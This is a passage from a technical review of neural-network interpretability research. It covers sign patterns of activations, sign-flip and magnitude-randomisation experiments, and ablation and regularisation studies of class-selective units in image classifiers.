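As the earlier example with 100 units showed, on/off states can together classify almost perfectly even if no unit has two peaks. This can hold even when the units are much weaker than in that example. Suppose two classes are equally common, and every unit's pre-activation has mean +0.25σ for one class and −0.25σ for the other. The gap of 0.5σ is a quarter of the gap needed for a second peak, so every histogram has a single peak and looks almost perfectly Gaussian.

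The sign of one unit indicates the right class with probability Φ(0.25), or 60%. If the noise is independent across units, choosing the class that most of the signs indicate gives the following accuracy.

| Units | Majority of the signs | Average of the full values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 101 | 98% | 99.4% |
| 401 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Binarising activations loses information, but using about 1.5 times as many units compensates for the loss. With 401 of these single-peaked units, one bit per unit is enough for almost perfect classification. Accurate classification from binarised activations is therefore not evidence that the units are bimodal.

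If a network fails when its activations are replaced by their signs, that would not be evidence against bimodality either. A unit whose activations form two well-separated clusters at 3σ and 9σ is positive for almost every input, so its sign carries almost no information, although a threshold at 6σ would separate the clusters.

Pooling depends heavily on the noise being independent between units. If the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1, the errors no longer cancel completely, and even an unlimited number of these units can't exceed 79% accuracy, whether we pool their signs or their full values.

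Göring and colleagues develop the same idea for a real output layer. The score for class c is

f_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c,

where the sum runs over the d units of the last hidden layer. They replace each magnitude Mⱼ with its average over all inputs for which unit j has the same sign. Each unit then takes only two values, and the score splits exactly into a part that depends on signs alone and a remainder.

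Suppose the sign of each unit adds m on average to the predicted class's lead over a rival, and the rest of each unit's contribution acts like independent noise with standard deviation s. In a layer of d units, the signs give a lead of d·m and the noise has standard deviation √d·s, so the ratio of lead to noise is (m/s)√d. With m = 0.1 and s = 1, the lead and the noise are both 10 in a layer of 100 units, but the lead is 1,000 and the noise 100 in a layer of 10,000.

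Their theorem uses this ratio, r, to limit how often the two-valued version and the full network can disagree. With C classes, they disagree on at most a share (C − 1) × average(1/r²) of inputs. If there were ten classes and r were 10 for every input, the limit would be 9%. If r were 3, the limit would be 100%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Width alone was not enough in practice. In networks with one hidden layer, the typical ratio stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 units, because the signs hardly favoured the predicted class. Deeper networks with SiLU typically reached ratios of about 4 to 10. With tanh, the ratio was only about 0.5, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee anything.

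The assumption of independent noise held only approximately. The average correlation between the units' remainders was at most 0.1 in absolute value in layers of up to 256 units, but it could rise to about 0.6 in layers of 512 or more. Göring and colleagues explain that most units in these wide layers were on for nearly every input or off for nearly every input, so few units varied in sign.

### Flipped signs and random magnitudes

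A classifier built from signs shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. Göring and colleagues therefore disturbed signs and magnitudes separately while the network ran. They used feed-forward networks on SVHN and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with four activation functions. In every hidden layer, they selected each unit with a fixed probability and applied one of two changes:

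- Sign flip. They multiplied the activation by −1 and let the error spread through the later layers.
- Random magnitude. They kept the sign but replaced the magnitude with the absolute value of a draw from a standard normal distribution. They also forced the signs in every later layer to be the same as in an undisturbed run.

| Change | ResNet-18 | Feed-forward, tanh | Feed-forward, other functions |
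| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of signs flipped | near chance | near chance | near chance |
| All magnitudes random | 93–95% accuracy | loses about 2 points | loses about 32 (SiLU), 34 (GELU) or 36 (ReLU) points |

Chance here is about 10%. The two changes are not equivalent, although Göring and colleagues take the striking contrast as evidence that signs dominate the computation.

Within one layer, flipping 20% of the signs does about as much damage as replacing all the magnitudes with random draws. If the layer's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between the old and new activations is 0.60 after the flips and 0.64 after the replacement. The large difference in the results must therefore come mostly from later layers, where sign errors accumulate but the forced signs undo the effects of the random magnitudes.

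For example, if 20% of the signs flip in the layer of 401 weak units, a majority vote over the signs still gives the right class about 99% of the time. A wide layer can easily tolerate that many errors once, but a deep network has to tolerate them in every layer.

Forcing the signs also makes the second test weaker than it sounds. When every magnitude in a feed-forward network is random, the last hidden layer contains the signs from the undisturbed network multiplied by random numbers, whatever happened in earlier layers. Randomising every layer is therefore no harsher than randomising only the last hidden layer. The test shows whether the output layer can work from the correct signs, but not whether the network could compute those signs without magnitudes.

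Göring and colleagues say the asymmetry is deliberate. If random magnitudes could spread freely, they would change signs in later layers, and the experiment would disturb both magnitudes and signs. That is a good reason for the design, but it means the two rows of the table don't measure whether signs or magnitudes matter more to an ordinary run.

The losses in feed-forward networks vary with the shape of the activation function. With tanh, reversing the sign of the pre-activation only reverses the sign of the output. With ReLU, GELU and SiLU, it also changes the size of the output, which the sign alone doesn't capture. One measure of what the sign misses is the average of the outputs for z = 1 and z = −1, which is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh. The losses come in the same order. Taken literally, the procedure also assigns a random negative value to a ReLU unit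 that is off, although ReLU never produces negative values.

The near-immunity of ResNet-18 is harder to interpret. Göring and colleagues attribute it to the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The network also averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer, which may contribute by cancelling much of the randomness in the magnitudes.

### When images of a class may not share a pattern

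A network could rely on the signs of its pre-activations and still give every training image its own arbitrary pattern. To test whether shared patterns matter for new images, Göring and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on similar patterns within a class. For each image, they passed every hidden pre-activation z through a steep sigmoid, σ(z/0.005), which gives values close to 1 for units that are on and close to 0 for the others. They then scaled the resulting vector g to length 1. The penalty is the average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over pairs of images i and j from the same class, so it is high when these images activate many of the same units.

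With this repulsion regulariser, SiLU networks with eight layers of 1,024 units still reached 97% training accuracy on SVHN, but their test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 83% for an ordinary network of this size. ReLU and GELU networks also did much worse on test images, while tanh networks were partly resistant.

The penalty also reduced purity, which fell to 0.34 in the SiLU network. Purity is the average share of an image's five nearest training images that have the same class as the image, with nearness measured by signs. Across ordinary networks of many sizes, purity and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83.

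Göring and colleagues conclude that shared patterns within a class are necessary for generalisation. Their experiment supports this for the networks they studied, although such a strong penalty could also harm generalisation in other ways, as they partly concede. The result is compatible with Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's finding that good networks separate subgroups within a class. Similar images in a subgroup can share a pattern, and the penalty discourages this for any two images of a class, including those in the same subgroup.

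All of this evidence comes from small image-classification datasets. Göring and colleagues leave language models and larger networks to future work, and say their theory is most informative for feed-forward networks.

### Removing units one at a time

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit by removing the unit's contribution. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) to test whether class-selective units matter more than others. A "single direction" is one unit's activation or a weighted sum of several units' activations. They studied a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

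For each unit, they computed a class selectivity index, which is CCMAS for the class with the highest mean activation. They then set the unit to zero for all inputs and measured how much the loss on test images changed. If selective units were more important, removing them should change the loss more. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and loss change was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes.

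However, accuracy over all classes understates the importance of selective units. Suppose that removing a perfect detector makes a network fail on every image of its class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. If removing another unit causes errors on 1% of the images in every class, accuracy falls by a full point, so that unit looks at least ten times as important even though the detector is indispensable for its class.

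*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing selective units lowered accuracy for specific classes, though not always for the class the unit preferred. Overall accuracy often stayed the same because accuracy on other classes rose.

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation made units less class-selective but increased their mutual information with the class. Unit B likewise has a lower selectivity index than unit A but supplies more information, so batch normalisation may favour units that respond to several classes. The study did not examine whether the activations of these units have two peaks.

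The value that replaces an activation also matters. Setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. The mean of a bimodal unit may lie between its two modes, at a value the unit almost never takes, whereas zero is usually a common value for ReLU units.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, examined how removing units affected each class. They trained one small convolutional architecture separately on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and handwritten Japanese characters, reaching accuracies of 99.0%, 91.2% and 95.3% respectively. Removing a few units from a layer did little harm to any of the three networks, so the main experiments removed a random half of one layer's units and repeated this 100 times.

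The damage was very uneven. For example, removing units from the first layer of the network for Japanese characters lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one character and by 0.4 for another. The units most selective for a class were not always the ones most active for it, and removing some units improved accuracy for a class. Meyes and colleagues conclude that none of the three measures (the size of a unit's activation, its selectivity and the effect of removing it) is enough on its own to show how important the unit is.

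### Redundancy hides a unit's contribution

Removing one unit can have a tiny effect even when the network relies on many units like it. Together, 101 of the weak units from the earlier example classify 97.9% of inputs correctly. Removing any one of them, with ties broken at random, lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Removing 50 lowers it to about 92%, and removing all 101 reduces it to chance.

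A unit's role is even harder to detect when the network contains exact copies of it. If a network has five copies of a detector and the next layer needs only one, removing any single copy has no effect, so even a perfect detector can have zero measured importance. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout encourages such copies, which fits the repeated local codes that Gale and colleagues found in networks with 90% dropout.

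This is a particular problem when comparing selective units with other units. If selective units have more copies, removing one will do less damage, even if the network relies just as much on the information they carry.

Removing units in groups avoids part of the problem. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units at once and reduced accuracy for a scene class to near chance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another study that confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but in which selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when units were removed cumulatively.

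Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, but in random order, to test whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units. Networks trained on partly random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that generalised best were more robust than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. Networks that generalise well thus seem to spread their information over more units, and removing one unit reveals least when information is spread this way.

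Meyes and colleagues also point out that if removing a unit does a lot of damage, the unit may be important by itself, or it may be part of an important path through several layers.

### Training networks for and against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos point out a more basic limit of ablation. It shows how a finished network copes without a unit that it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. To test this, they changed the training itself by minimising

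loss = cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity),

where the average is taken first over the units in each hidden layer and then over the layers. A negative α discourages class selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, with the following results.

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
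| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | falls by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | falls by 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | falls by about 1 point |

A ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, also gained more than one point. Encouraging selectivity instead lowered the ResNet18's accuracy significantly even at the smallest increase tested, and a strong increase (α = 5) brought it down to about 25%. With a strength of 2 in both cases, networks trained against selectivity were about six points more accurate than networks trained for it.

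A network could get around the penalty by storing the same information in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted sums of units with the highest possible selectivity. The selectivity of these sums also fell, which suggests that the networks had not simply moved it from single units into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest possible selectivity stayed about the same.

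The selectivity index misses units that identify a class by being low. Suppose unit A were inverted, so that it is at 6σ for nine classes and at 0 for the tenth. It would still have two clear peaks and identify the tenth class almost perfectly, but its selectivity index would be only about 0.05, because the highest class mean would barely exceed the average of the others. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty and keep many units that single out a class. This is probably not the main explanation for Leavitt and Morcos's results, because they report similar effects when measuring mutual information, which would not fall if units were merely inverted.

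The experiments show that these image classifiers don't need high class selectivity in single units, but the networks may still need bimodal units, since units like B can have two clean peaks with a fairly low selectivity index.

Accuracy on clean images is only one measure of performance. Meta AI (2020) reports in a summary of this research that networks with less selectivity handled blur and noise better but were more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them.

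### Selectivity early in training

Leavitt and Morcos left open why networks develop class-selective units if they work as well without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) suggest that these units are useful at the start of training and partly remain afterwards. They tracked ResNet-50 networks during training on ImageNet and divided the layers into four successive modules.

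Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. It fell quickly in the first three modules over the next three to five epochs and levelled off, but it stayed high in the last module.

To test whether selective units also mattered more at the start of training, Ranadive and colleagues stopped training at different epochs and removed units cumulatively, beginning with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this reduced accuracy more early in training than later, relative to the accuracy at the time. The pattern was less clear in the second module. But in all three, removing random units reduced accuracy even more at every epoch, so the most selective units were never the most important. In the last module, removing selective units reduced accuracy more than removing random ones throughout training.

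They then varied when the penalty on selectivity began. Networks penalised from the start of training ended up significantly less accurate than networks without the penalty, but when the penalty began at epoch 5, the final accuracy was not substantially different. Class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network may therefore be largely left over from the first few epochs.

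This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which applying a penalty from the start of training improved a ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos had also tried introducing the penalty gradually over the first epochs, with similar results. The datasets differ, and the strength of the penalty may differ too.

Why early selectivity helps is also uncertain. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly during the first epochs than later. They take this as a sign that the network is almost linear at that stage, and speculate that late layers then make crude decisions using the output of class-selective units in earlier layers, which they receive through the skip connections.
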